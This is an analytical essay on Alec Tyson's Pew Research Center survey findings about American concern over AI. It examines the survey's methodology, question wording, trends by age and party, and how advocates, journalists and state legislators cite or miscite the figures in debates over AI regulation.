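# Alec Tyson's Pew findings as evidence in debates over AI risk and regulation

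## What Alec Tyson and Pew measured

Alec Tyson is a survey researcher and a former associate director of research at the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. He is cited in debates about artificial intelligence because of a short August 2023 article in which he and a colleague, Emma Kikuchi, reported that 52 percent of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38 percent eight months earlier. Pew first asked Americans the question in 2021 and has repeated it every year since. People who want governments to slow AI down or regulate it cite the results as a sign that the public agrees with them. Whether the results support that claim depends first on what Pew asked, whom it asked, and how the answers have changed.

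### Tyson's work on AI

At Pew, Tyson studied public views of science and technology, and he also wrote about climate change, generations, partisanship and trust in scientists. His main publications on AI appeared within two years. He was the last of four named authors of *AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022), a March 2022 report that drew on the November 2021 survey in which Pew first asked the question. Pew asked it a second time in December 2022 and published the results the following February in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023). Tyson was also on the primary research team for Pew's study of AI in medicine, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), published a week later. He was careful at the time not to overstate how settled such opinions were, and KION, a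 local broadcaster, quoted him as saying, "Awareness of AI is still developing."

The most cited article is Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), by Tyson and Kikuchi. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Tyson as an associate director in its acknowledgments, but other people led that research. His Pew staff page now describes him as a former associate director. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) reported the June 2025 result in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and McClain and Park (2026) reported the June 2026 result in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

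Pew is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. It calls itself a "nonpartisan, nonadvocacy fact tank" and takes no policy positions, so Tyson and Kikuchi drew no conclusion about what the government should do. Readers who draw one from the figures are making their own inference.

### The American Trends Panel

The answers come from the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. The panel is a probability sample, meaning that people are chosen at random and cannot volunteer. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, recruitment since 2018 has started from a random sample of households on the Postal Service's list of residential addresses. Pew writes to each household, asks the adult with the next birthday to take one survey, and at the end invites that person to take more. The earliest members,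 from 2014 to 2017, were recruited through random telephone dialling. Dorene Asare-Marfo, who manages the panel, said in an interview with Gramlich (2024), *Q&A*, that Pew uses this design because polls that anyone can join attract some people who take part only for the payment and answer carelessly or insincerely.

Pew selects people at random, but most of those selected do not take part. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives the response rate at each stage for the June 2026 survey. About 12 percent of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74 percent of those Pew then invited to join the panel agreed, 40 percent of those who joined were still active, and 86 percent of the members sampled for this survey completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent.

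Pew deals with the losses by weighting. Each member starts with a weight that reflects his or her chance of recruitment. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the country on age, gender, education, race, region, party, religion, internet use, volunteering and, in the latest survey, turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Someone from a group that rarely answers surveys counts for more. Weighting can correct only for the characteristics on the list. If people who dislike technology are less willing to join a mostly online panel, even compared with others who use the internet just as often, the published level of concern will be somewhat too low. A bias in the other direction is also possible. Either bias would probably be present every year, so it would cast more doubt on the finding that 52 percent are concerned than on the 14-point rise.

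Pew also publishes a margin of error, which is how far a survey figure may be from the true one because only a sample answered. For the whole sample, it was plus or minus 1.4 percentage points in December 2022 and August 2023, when about 11,000 people took part each time. It was 1.6 points in 2024 and 2025, with a little over 5,000 people each, and 1.8 points in 2026, with 3,488. The margin does not cover errors from question wording or the people who never joined.

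### The question

Pew prints the exact wording of its questions, with the full results, in a document called a topline. In the topline for June 2026, from Pew Research Center (2026), the concerned-versus-excited question begins "Overall, would you say the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI)" and ends "in daily life makes you feel…". Respondents choose one of three answers:

- More excited than concerned
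- More concerned than excited
- Equally concerned and excited

Pew varies the order of the first two from person to person and always puts the third last.

The question measures which of two feelings is stronger, not how strong either one is. Someone who is mildly uneasy about chatbots and has no enthusiasm for them gives the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe. The question also has no option for people who feel neither or don't know. In the Pew Research Center (2026) questionnaire, telephone interviewers can record "don't know" if a respondent says it unprompted, but online respondents can only pick one of the three answers or leave the question blank. Only 1 or 2 percent give no answer. The "equally" group probably includes some people who feel very little either way and others who feel both strongly.

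### Six readings

These are the results in full, as percentages of US adults.

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | under 0.5 |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 1 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 2 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 1 |
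| June 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 1 |

Concern has risen 15 points since 2021, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and August 2023. Sampling error cannot account for a change that large, since each survey has a margin of error of 1.4 points and the margin on the difference between them is about 2 points.

The "equally" group shrank by ten points over those eight months and the "more excited" group by five. People who became more worried in 2023 may therefore have more often started with mixed feelings than with enthusiasm, although these totals don't show how individuals changed their views. Tyson and Kikuchi found that concern rose both among people who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard a little.

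Since then the total has hardly changed. The last four readings are 52, 51, 50 and 52 percent, and the differences between them are within sampling error. Americans are more concerned about AI than they were in 2021, but it would be misleading to cite this question as evidence that the public as a whole grows more concerned every year.

### Two changes of method, and why they don't explain 2023

Pew has not run the survey in exactly the same way throughout, so a change in procedure might explain the jump.

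In November 2021 Pew asked about the increased use of "artificial intelligence computer programs", after defining them as programs designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. From December 2022 it dropped the words "computer programs" and moved the definition to the preceding question, which asked how much the respondent had heard or read about AI. The share of people who were concerned was 37 percent under the old wording and 38 percent under the new, and Kennedy and colleagues described the two sets of views as about the same. The share who were excited fell from 18 to 15 percent, and nobody can tell how much of that drop came from the new wording.

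Pew also began to offer telephone interviews in mid-2024. Until then everyone had answered online, and Pew had supplied a tablet and a data plan to members without internet access at home. Asare-Marfo told Gramlich that this approach had captured offline Americans less well than Pew had hoped. A new contractor, SSRS, took over the fieldwork from Ipsos the same year.

Few people use the telephone option. Pew Research Center (2024) counted 215 telephone interviews among 5,410 respondents in what appears to be the August 2024 survey, and the June 2026 survey had 126 among 3,488. Each is about 4 percent of the sample. Before weighting, a group that small could shift the total by a few points at most, and only if its members answered very differently from everyone else. The total moved by one point between 2023 and 2024, the first pair of surveys on either side of the change.

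Neither the change of wording nor the telephone interviews can have caused the jump, because the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys both came after the wording changed and before the telephone interviews. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) for the December survey and the topline of the same name for August have the same definition, preceding question and question wording. Ipsos ran both surveys entirely online and invited every active member of the panel to both.

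Most of the respondents were also the same people in both surveys. The panel had 12,448 active members in December 2022. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2023), it had 12,932 the following August, of whom only 571 had joined that year. Given how many members answered each time, at least 9,000 of the 11,201 people in the August survey must have taken the December one too. New members can therefore explain very little of the 14-point rise, and most of it has to come from people who changed their answer between December and August.

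This leaves open the possibility that membership itself had changed them. People who keep answering questions about a subject may start to pay more attention to it, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Pew looked for the effect in 2021 and found no sign that it distorted estimates of news consumption, political discussion, partisanship or voting, although joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. Opinions about AI were not on that list. Still, conditioning should build up gradually as people take more surveys, and it is hard to see why it would add 14 points in eight months and then nothing for three years.

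A better objection is that people had different technologies in mind when they answered. TechNewsWorld quoted a commentator named Castro, who argued that respondents in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies" and that nobody was then asking consumers about large language models. This is very likely right. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, chatbots were the most common answer by a wide margin, at 29 percent. But the objection only counts against reading the series as Americans reconsidering the same technology and liking it less, because the rise in concern is just as real if they were reacting to a new one.

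### Younger and older adults

The flat total since 2023 conceals a good deal of movement by age. By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center, but the age groups were still shifting. McClain and Park give the percentage in each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
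| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern jumped in every age group in 2023. Among adults under 30, it then dipped slightly before climbing 16 points in two years and reaching a majority for the first time in 2026. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults has narrowed from 19 points in 2023 to 4 now.

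McClain and Park focus on young people, but the results for people aged 50 to 64 are nearly as striking. Concern in that group has fallen by 12 points since 2023, and it is now the least concerned of the four age groups. The national figure has stayed level partly because concern rose among the young while it fell in this group.

Figures for a single age group are less certain than those for the full sample. In the 2023 survey, a subgroup of 789 people had a margin of error of 5.3 points. The 2024 drop among under-30s, from 42 to 39 percent, may well be noise. The 16-point rise that followed is too large to dismiss as noise.

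The last part of that climb coincides with a third, smaller change in the survey. In June 2025, respondents read a definition of AI just before the question (Pew Research Center, 2025, topline). By February 2026 Pew had dropped the definition from its question about how much people had heard, and the published questionnaire for June 2026 has none before the concerned-versus-excited question. Perhaps without the definition's mention of speech and pictures, young adults thought more readily of chatbots or of their job prospects. Nobody has tested this, and it could explain only the step from 47 to 55 percent, since the equally large step from 39 to 47 came while the definition was still in use. Over the same twelve months, concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by five points, so dropping the definition did not push everyone in the same direction.

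## The case that the public wants caution and regulation

Politicians, journalists and campaigners who cite Pew's figures usually do so in a sentence or two while making another point, and they rarely spell out the argument. In full, it would run roughly as follows. Americans who are mainly worried about the spread of AI outnumber those who are mainly excited by more than five to one. This imbalance has lasted since 2023, even as far more people have started using AI, and it is about the same among Republicans and Democrats. When Pew asked about regulation and the speed of AI development, the answers also leaned toward caution. So most voters want politicians to regulate AI, and those who vote to block regulation are going against them.

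The claims about concern are well supported. In their 2023 article for Pew Research Center, Tyson and Kikuchi found that concern outweighed excitement in every major demographic group. Even among adults under 30, then the least worried age group, the concerned outnumbered the excited by more than two to one. In Pew's 2025 survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned, so legislators of either party can cite the result as their own voters' view.

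But someone can dislike AI and dislike government intervention even more. To get from concern to regulation, the argument needs Pew's more direct questions.

### What Pew asked about regulation and pace

In July 2023 Pew asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating chatbots or not far enough. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 131 Internet Topline* (2023) gives the wording and results. In August 2024 Pew asked everyone in the survey a similar question about AI in general and "the U.S. government", with an added "not sure" option. Pew also asked in that survey whether people were comfortable with the control they had over AI in their own lives or wanted more. Both questions are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025). In February 2026 Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly,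 too slowly or at about the right pace, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers.

| Survey and subject | Who answered | More cautious answer (%) | Less cautious answer (%) | Other answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023, regulating chatbots | 3,813 adults who had heard of ChatGPT | Not far enough: 67 | Too far: 31 | No answer: 2 |
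| August 2024, regulating AI | 5,410 adults | Not far enough: 58 | Too far: 21 | Not sure: 21 |
| August 2024, control over AI in one's own life | 5,410 adults | Want more: 55 | Comfortable: 19 | Not sure: 26 |
| February 2026, pace of AI | 5,119 adults | Too quickly: 63 | Too slowly: 2 | Right pace: 19; not sure: 16 |

Most people in each party worried more about too little regulation than too much. For chatbots in 2023, Pew Research Center (2023) put the shares at 75 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans. For AI in general a year later, they were 64 and 55 percent, according to McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. Joe Biden was still president in August 2024, so most Republicans were more worried about doing too little even with a Democratic administration in charge of the regulating. (Anyone who wants the "not sure"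 share should take it from the topline, because McClain and colleagues accidentally swap the public's figure with the one for the AI experts Pew also surveyed.)

In 2023, respondents had to choose a side or leave the question blank, but in 2024 a fifth of respondents chose "not sure", so the fall from 67 to 58 percent doesn't mean that people cared less about regulation. Among those who did choose a side, the share who worried more about too little regulation was about 68 percent in 2023 and about 73 percent in 2024. Pew had also changed both the technology in the question and the group answering it, so these figures aren't good evidence of a rise either.

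The result is more lopsided on the pace of AI. People who thought AI was advancing too quickly outnumbered those who thought it too slow by about thirty to one, even though respondents could have chosen the easier answers "about the right pace" or "not sure". Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a nearly identical result from an October poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cited an Economist/YouGov poll in which 68 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast.

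None of this amounts to support for a law. In the 2024 regulation question, Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not go far enough. Someone who expects Congress to do nothing, and has no idea what it should do, can honestly answer "not go far enough". So can someone who wants one narrow rule on deepfakes and otherwise wants the industry left alone. Pew offered no answer for people who expected the government to get regulation about right. The pace question did not mention government, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may want companies to slow down voluntarily.

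Still, people who want fewer rules are unlikely to say they worry more about having too few. The 2024 result is fair evidence that Americans with a view on the matter lean towards wanting more regulation than they expect to get, which is much more than one can infer from the concerned-versus-excited question.

Pew itself has sometimes blurred the difference. In its summary of the 2024 survey, Pew wrote that similar shares of the public and of AI experts "want more control and regulation of AI". The figures under that heading are the 55 percent who wanted more control over AI in their own lives and the finding that more people feared lax regulation than excessive regulation. A reporter who relied on the summary could overstate the result in good faith.

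Those arguing that the public supports regulation can now cite polls that asked about it directly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, with majorities of Democrats (74 percent), independents (56 percent) and Republicans (61 percent) in favour of more. Navigator is a progressive polling project and lacks Pew's neutrality, but its result is in the direction one would expect from Pew's findings. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Senator Bernie Sanders argued for federal action by citing a Quinnipiac poll instead of Pew. In that poll, 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

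### Journalists

Most news coverage in 2023 reported the jump in concern and little else. Shaw (2023) covered it for Fox News in *Increasing number of Americans say they are more concerned than excited*, and the conservative magazine The American Spectator did so in *Concerns Are Mounting About Artificial Intelligence*. Tyson told TechNewsWorld that the rise was "a notable shift in public opinion", which describes the change but draws no conclusion from it.

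Courthouse News' *Americans concerned about growth of AI tech as Congress eyes regulation* went further, mostly by placing the survey alongside proposals for regulation. It opened with lawmakers scrambling to agree on how to regulate AI, gave the 52 percent figure, and then described a plan by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to make AI vendors obtain federal licences. The reporter also asked Blumenthal's office to comment on the survey and got no immediate reply. The article never claims that the 52 percent support licensing, but a reader could easily conclude that they do.

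Two years later, Tech Brew (2025) made a similar connection in an article on Pew's finding that the parties were now equally concerned, noting that 99 senators had voted that summer against a moratorium on state regulation of AI. The two facts are consistent, but Pew did not publish the party comparison until November, so it cannot have influenced the vote. At most, the senators were responding to similar concern among their own constituents.

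Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) used the series differently. It focused on the 55 percent of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited, and linked the loss of enthusiasm to worries about jobs and society. Among adults under 30, 73 percent expected AI to take away jobs over the next two decades. In an earlier newsletter, Axios had concluded from Pew's 2025 data that Americans were starting to set limits on what they would hand over to AI. Both conclusions concern what people expect and will accept in their own lives, and Pew's questions support such conclusions better than they support a claim about legislation.

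### Advocates and AI safety writers

Advocates on the right and the left have both drawn policy conclusions from Pew's work. In *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, concluded from the 52 percent figure and the 14-point rise that AI policies dealing with privacy and other concerns "could draw bipartisan support". Later data support this modest claim, but the project listed results only by age and familiarity with AI, not by party. The party breakdown that Pew published the same day, in its article on chatbots, would have been better evidence.

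Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, cited Pew in October 2025 while attacking a bill by Senator Ted Cruz that it believed would let AI companies escape federal safety rules. Its *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) included Pew's finding that 61 percent of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. The group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, concluded that Americans "clearly want accountability and government oversight of AI".

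The Pew figure is the weakest support on that list. People who want more control over AI in their own lives might want a law, but they might equally want a switch that turns off the AI summaries in a search engine. In Demand Progress's own poll, which addressed regulation much more directly, 57 percent of voters wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if progress slowed, and 79 percent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. But those questions came from a campaigning organisation, which presumably cited Pew as well partly because Pew is neutral.

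Advocates also pass the finding about the parties directly to politicians. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, wrote its *AI Legislative Guide* for legislators' offices. The guide says that Republicans and Democrats are equally concerned about AI in everyday life, which is almost word for word Pew's headline of November 2025.

Among people who work on the risks of advanced AI, the fullest discussion of these findings is Rob Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that now concentrates on AI. Yam cited the 50 percent result for 2025 and said that reporters always focused on the 61 percent who wanted more control. Wiblin thought people in the AI world, including his own circle, were "completely out of touch" with the public, and that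 if AI became a top political issue, the debate could go in directions that company leaders did not expect.

Yam was more guarded. She argued that public opinion matters partly because it affects what policymakers prioritise, but she said she could not predict whether a "techlash", a public revolt against the technology, was coming or whether it would prove "a nothing burger".

The interview also gives reason for caution about counting the 50 percent as supporters of AI safety. Pew had asked people who rated the risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, from 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Seventeen percent cited loss of control over AI, which many AI safety researchers worry about most, and 11 percent cited deliberate misuse. Wiblin said he shared the worry about human abilities but would not have put it at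 the top of his list. Yam quoted a schoolteacher who feared that children would stop learning to think for themselves, and a law written to prevent loss of control might do very little about that.

### Lawmakers

Tyson took part in one event aimed at Congress, as a panellist at a briefing in the Rayburn House Office Building in Washington on 21 May 2024. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology, organised the briefing to present a survey by its Center for Data Innovation and the polling firm Public First. The other panellists were two partners or directors of Public First and an academic from Elon University.

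ITIF's announcement *Insights on US Public Opinion on AI* (2024) predicted that Congress would "proceed cautiously" where voters thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and would move faster where they expected it to improve their lives. This forecast of politicians' behavior is ITIF's, not Tyson's, but it shows that people on the pro-technology side also expected public concern to affect legislation. On their view, though, the effect would vary by use of AI, so a single national figure for concern would be of little help in predicting it.

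Sixty-two state legislators from 32 states cited Pew more directly in an open letter on the website of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which argued that states should pass AI laws. The letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, cites the 52 percent who were more concerned than excited, and the small share who were mainly excited, as evidence that building trust in AI "remains a challenge". The legislators concluded that they had to address the risks so that people would trust the technology enough to benefit from it. This argument is friendlier to the industry than Demand Progress's, and it requires weaker evidence because it doesn't depend on the public having asked for anything. A copy of the IAPP page, printed on 25 February 2025, is among the testimony to a committee of the Maryland legislature.

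### One citation traced to its sources

Three months later some state legislators used Pew's findings again, in a letter opposing a federal budget provision that would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The letter, dated 14 May 2025, is on Senator Kristen Gonzalez's New York State Senate page. She wrote it with seven legislators from six other states and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry.

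Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025) wrote in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* that the public was "calling for meaningful oversight". They cited a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. They also cited what they described as a Pew survey, in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about "AI's potential" and 67 percent doubted that government oversight would be "sufficient or timely".

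Their link for the Pew figures goes to the April 2025 chapter by McClain and colleagues, which contains neither number. The chapter reports the August 2024 survey, in which 51 percent said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

The 52 percent figure comes from Tyson and Kikuchi, and no other Pew reading up to the date of the letter was 52. Gonzalez and colleagues may have taken it from the earlier open letter, which they link to elsewhere and in which the legislators also wrote of concern about "AI's potential". Pew had asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, so "potential" shifts the subject slightly from what AI is doing now to what it might do later. The one-point difference between 52 and 51 is trivial.

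The 67 percent matters more. It almost certainly comes from the July 2023 question about chatbots. (Gottfried and colleagues also report a 67 percent, for people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, but that survey took place nine months after the letter.) If so, the letter changes the finding in four ways:

- The two figures come from separate surveys, of 5,057 and 11,201 people. Pew released both results on 28 August 2023, which probably explains how they became one.
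- Pew put the question only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, and the letter applies the answer to all Americans.
- The question was about regulating chatbots, and the letter is about AI in general.
- Respondents chose the greater of two worries. They did not say that they doubted regulation would be sufficient, and nothing in the question was about whether it would come in time.

Pew Research Center put its question about regulation only to people who had heard of ChatGPT. It reported that 24 percent of that group had used ChatGPT, which amounted to 18 percent of all adults, so the group was about three quarters of adults. Two thirds of the group worried more about too little regulation of chatbots than too much, so the survey shows this worry among roughly half of all American adults. The quarter who had not heard of ChatGPT may have agreed, but Pew did not ask them.

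Others have made the same mistake. Governing, a magazine for state and local officials, gave the 67 percent as a share of all respondents. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT’s Reach Limited Among U.S. Adults, Pew Research Shows* reported it as "67% want more government regulation of chatbots". Even Pew had to correct its own chart in October 2023, because the chart had described the figures as covering employed adults.

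The New York case is odd because the linked page had better evidence. The 2024 survey covered all adults and AI of every kind, and its party figures of 64 and 55 percent would have supported the authors' next sentence, that public scepticism "crosses party lines". They could accurately have written that 51 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that 58 percent worried more about the US government doing too little to regulate it than about it doing too much. The 58 percent figure is less striking than 67 percent, but it would have supported the argument just as well.

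Even when reported accurately, the Pew finding does not show that the public supported the vote the authors wanted. Pew had asked about the federal government, but the authors' dispute with Congress was over whether states could regulate. People who fear that Washington will do too little might want their state to step in, or they might want Washington to set one rule for the whole country.

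## Do people know enough about AI for their answers to count?

Anyone who cites Pew's figures assumes that respondents had a view of AI before Pew asked for one. At the start of his interview with Yam for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that a critic might argue it is too soon to say what most people believe about AI, because they have not thought about it or used it much. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that many surveys are written on the assumption that respondents are familiar with AI, and don't measure what they know. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, criticised Pew and the polling company Ipsos for asking about AI as though it were "a single stable concept", when respondents have different technologies in mind.

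Suppose a man who cannot explain what AI is takes Pew's survey. The concerned-versus-excited question offers three answers, none of them "I don't know", so he picks one. Pew counts his answer the same as a software engineer's. If enough respondents are like him, part of the 52 percent consists of opinions formed on the spot, and a slightly different question would have produced different ones.

### Non-attitudes

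Survey researchers call an answer like his a non-attitude, meaning it was made up on the spot by someone who had no opinion before being asked. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). Many of them changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but both predicted them equally well.

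Converse concluded that on each issue some people held a fixed opinion, a few really changed their minds, and the rest answered as if they were flipping a coin. The clearest case was a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. He estimated that less than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on it.

Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute that followed. Critics such as Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson reanalysed the same interviews and attributed most of the instability in answers to the questions. Smith doubted there was a sharp line between real and invented opinions, but he found plenty of evidence that people offer opinions on things they know little about. In one study from the 1950s, between 14 and 47 percent of people who could not define a term in a question answered the question anyway. In a Gallup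 poll, 96 percent had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but a quarter did not know whether it was balanced at the time.

Random guessing can't explain much of the Pew result. If people without an opinion choose evenly among the three answers, they add the same amount to each. That amount can't be more than 9 percentage points, because Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that the smallest group, the mainly excited, was 9 percent of the sample. So at most 27 percent of the sample was guessing. Removing that many guessers would leave 43 percent of the full sample concerned, 28 percent with mixed feelings and no one mainly excited.

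People with no settled opinion might not spread their guesses evenly across the answers. They could choose "equally" because it feels safe, or repeat the tone of news coverage. Yam said that when Pew asked people to describe the risks in their own words, a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and she thought such films had primed even people who knew little about the technology. An opinion that comes from a film is not well informed, but someone who has held it for decades isn't inventing it to answer the survey.

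Pew's researchers are well placed to settle this because thousands of the same panel members have answered the question more than once. They could repeat Converse's comparison of each person's answers over time, but in their articles on the series they report only the totals.

### What respondents know

Pew tested people's knowledge of AI in December 2022, in the same survey that found 38 percent more concerned than excited. Kennedy and colleagues asked six multiple-choice questions about everyday uses of AI, each with one right answer, three wrong ones and a "not sure" option. Sixty-eight percent knew that fitness trackers use AI to analyse exercise and sleep, 65 percent recognised it in customer service chatbots, and 51 percent recognised it in email services that sort out spam. Thirty percent got all six right, and 31 percent got two or fewer. Fifty-three percent of people with a postgraduate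 degree got all six right, compared with 14 percent of those with a high school education or less.

Nearly a third of adults failed to recognise AI in most of these examples. This is a gap in knowledge, but the test was narrow. Someone can be unaware that spam filters use AI and still have good reason to fear losing their job to AI, just as someone can want a balanced budget without knowing the size of the deficit.

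People have since heard more about AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *What do Americans think AI is?* that 48 percent had heard or read a lot about it by February 2026, up from 26 percent in 2022, and that 96 percent had heard at least a little. About half of adults did not use chatbots at all. Apart from chatbots, the first technologies to come to mind included robots or science fiction (8 percent), images and videos (7 percent) and search engines (3 percent). Second Raven is right that these people aren't all judging the same thing, but most of the common answers were real examples of AI.

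People can have heard of AI without understanding it. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), most Americans knew that generative AI can "hallucinate", or present false information as fact, but 41.5 percent agreed at least somewhat that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who believe that have less reason to worry about losing control of AI, so this kind of ignorance probably makes the public less concerned.

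Yam said that Pew writes its questions with poorly informed respondents in mind. She thinks of a retired aunt who has not used a computer at work for at least a decade. Pew would not use a term like "algorithmic bias" in a question for the general public, and Yam would avoid even saying that AI recognises patterns in data, because the aunt might wonder what "data" and "patterns" meant. Pew asks about broad attitudes instead, and often offers "not sure" as an answer. But a question simple enough for everyone can't also specify which kind of AI it means.

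Many people choose "not sure" when a survey offers it. Yam put the share as high as the low twenties in percentage terms on some questions, but it can be higher. In 2024 a third of adults were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and Yam compared them to undecided voters. In June 2026, 33 percent told Pew they were not sure which nation was more advanced in developing AI.

People can be unsure about AI's effects and still have a preference about its use, since not knowing how something will turn out can be a good reason to feel uneasy about it. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that large shares were unsure about AI's impact on healthcare. Yet 60 percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable.

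The main weakness of the concerned-versus-excited question is that it has no "don't know" option. Smith cited experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which offering that option typically raised the share who chose it by 20 to 25 points. If 25 percent of Pew's respondents chose it, and the other three groups shrank in proportion, concern would drop to about 39 percent. If all 25 points came from the concerned, concern would drop to 27 percent. Pew could not report a majority in either case, but the concerned would still outnumber the excited by at least three to one.

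### How far wording moves the answers

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys about AI, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. In one, by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good". This agreement suggests that people don't mostly invent their opinions about AI on the spot, because if they did, surveys with different questions should disagree about which side is ahead.

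The table below compares the other four. Gallup's negative figure comes from Wilkins's *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (2026). The Annenberg figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, which covers an earlier survey than the one Roser used.

| Survey (2026) | Choice offered | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Everyone else (%) | Negative answers per positive one |
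| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52 | 9 | 39 | 5.8 |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | More harm than good, or the reverse | 39 | 9 | 52 | 4.3 |
| Annenberg, February–March | Negative or positive impact on the country over ten years | 42 | 17 | 41 | 2.5 |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55 | 34 | 11 | 1.6 |

All four lean the same way, but by very different amounts. Roser pointed out that when a survey offers a middle answer, many people take it and fewer give a positive one. In the Quinnipiac poll, where only 11 percent did not pick a side, a third of Americans were positive about AI. The surveys also differed in subject and method, so the middle answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But anyone who says that worried Americans outnumber excited ones by more than five to one should add that this ratio comes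 from Pew's question, and that other reasonable questions give much lower ratios.

Roser's title goes slightly too far, because at least one way of asking produces a different result. Second Raven cited a 2025 Ipsos poll in which 42 percent of Americans thought the benefits of AI products and services outweighed the drawbacks and 41 percent thought the opposite. It then put the same statement to 500 adults, of whom 50 percent agreed that the benefits were greater and 20 percent disagreed. It also used an AI interviewer to ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62 percent agreed and 10 percent disagreed. Among the 36 percent who had also considered society, 31 percent agreed and 39 percent disagreed.

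The sample was small, and Second Raven has an interest in the result because it recommends such interviews as an improvement on ordinary polls. The finding is still plausible, because a person can believe both that AI is useful at work and that it is bad for the country, and which belief the survey records may depend on the wording. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a single question, but it doesn't mean that people have no opinion.

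Pew's middle answer also lets people report the same result in very different ways. In 2026, 52 percent of Americans were mainly concerned, 9 percent were mainly excited, and 37 percent had mixed feelings. One can therefore say that 89 percent were at least as concerned as excited, or that 46 percent were at least as excited as concerned. Both statements are true, and the two figures add up to more than 100 percent because each includes the middle group. A campaigner would naturally quote the first and an AI company the second.

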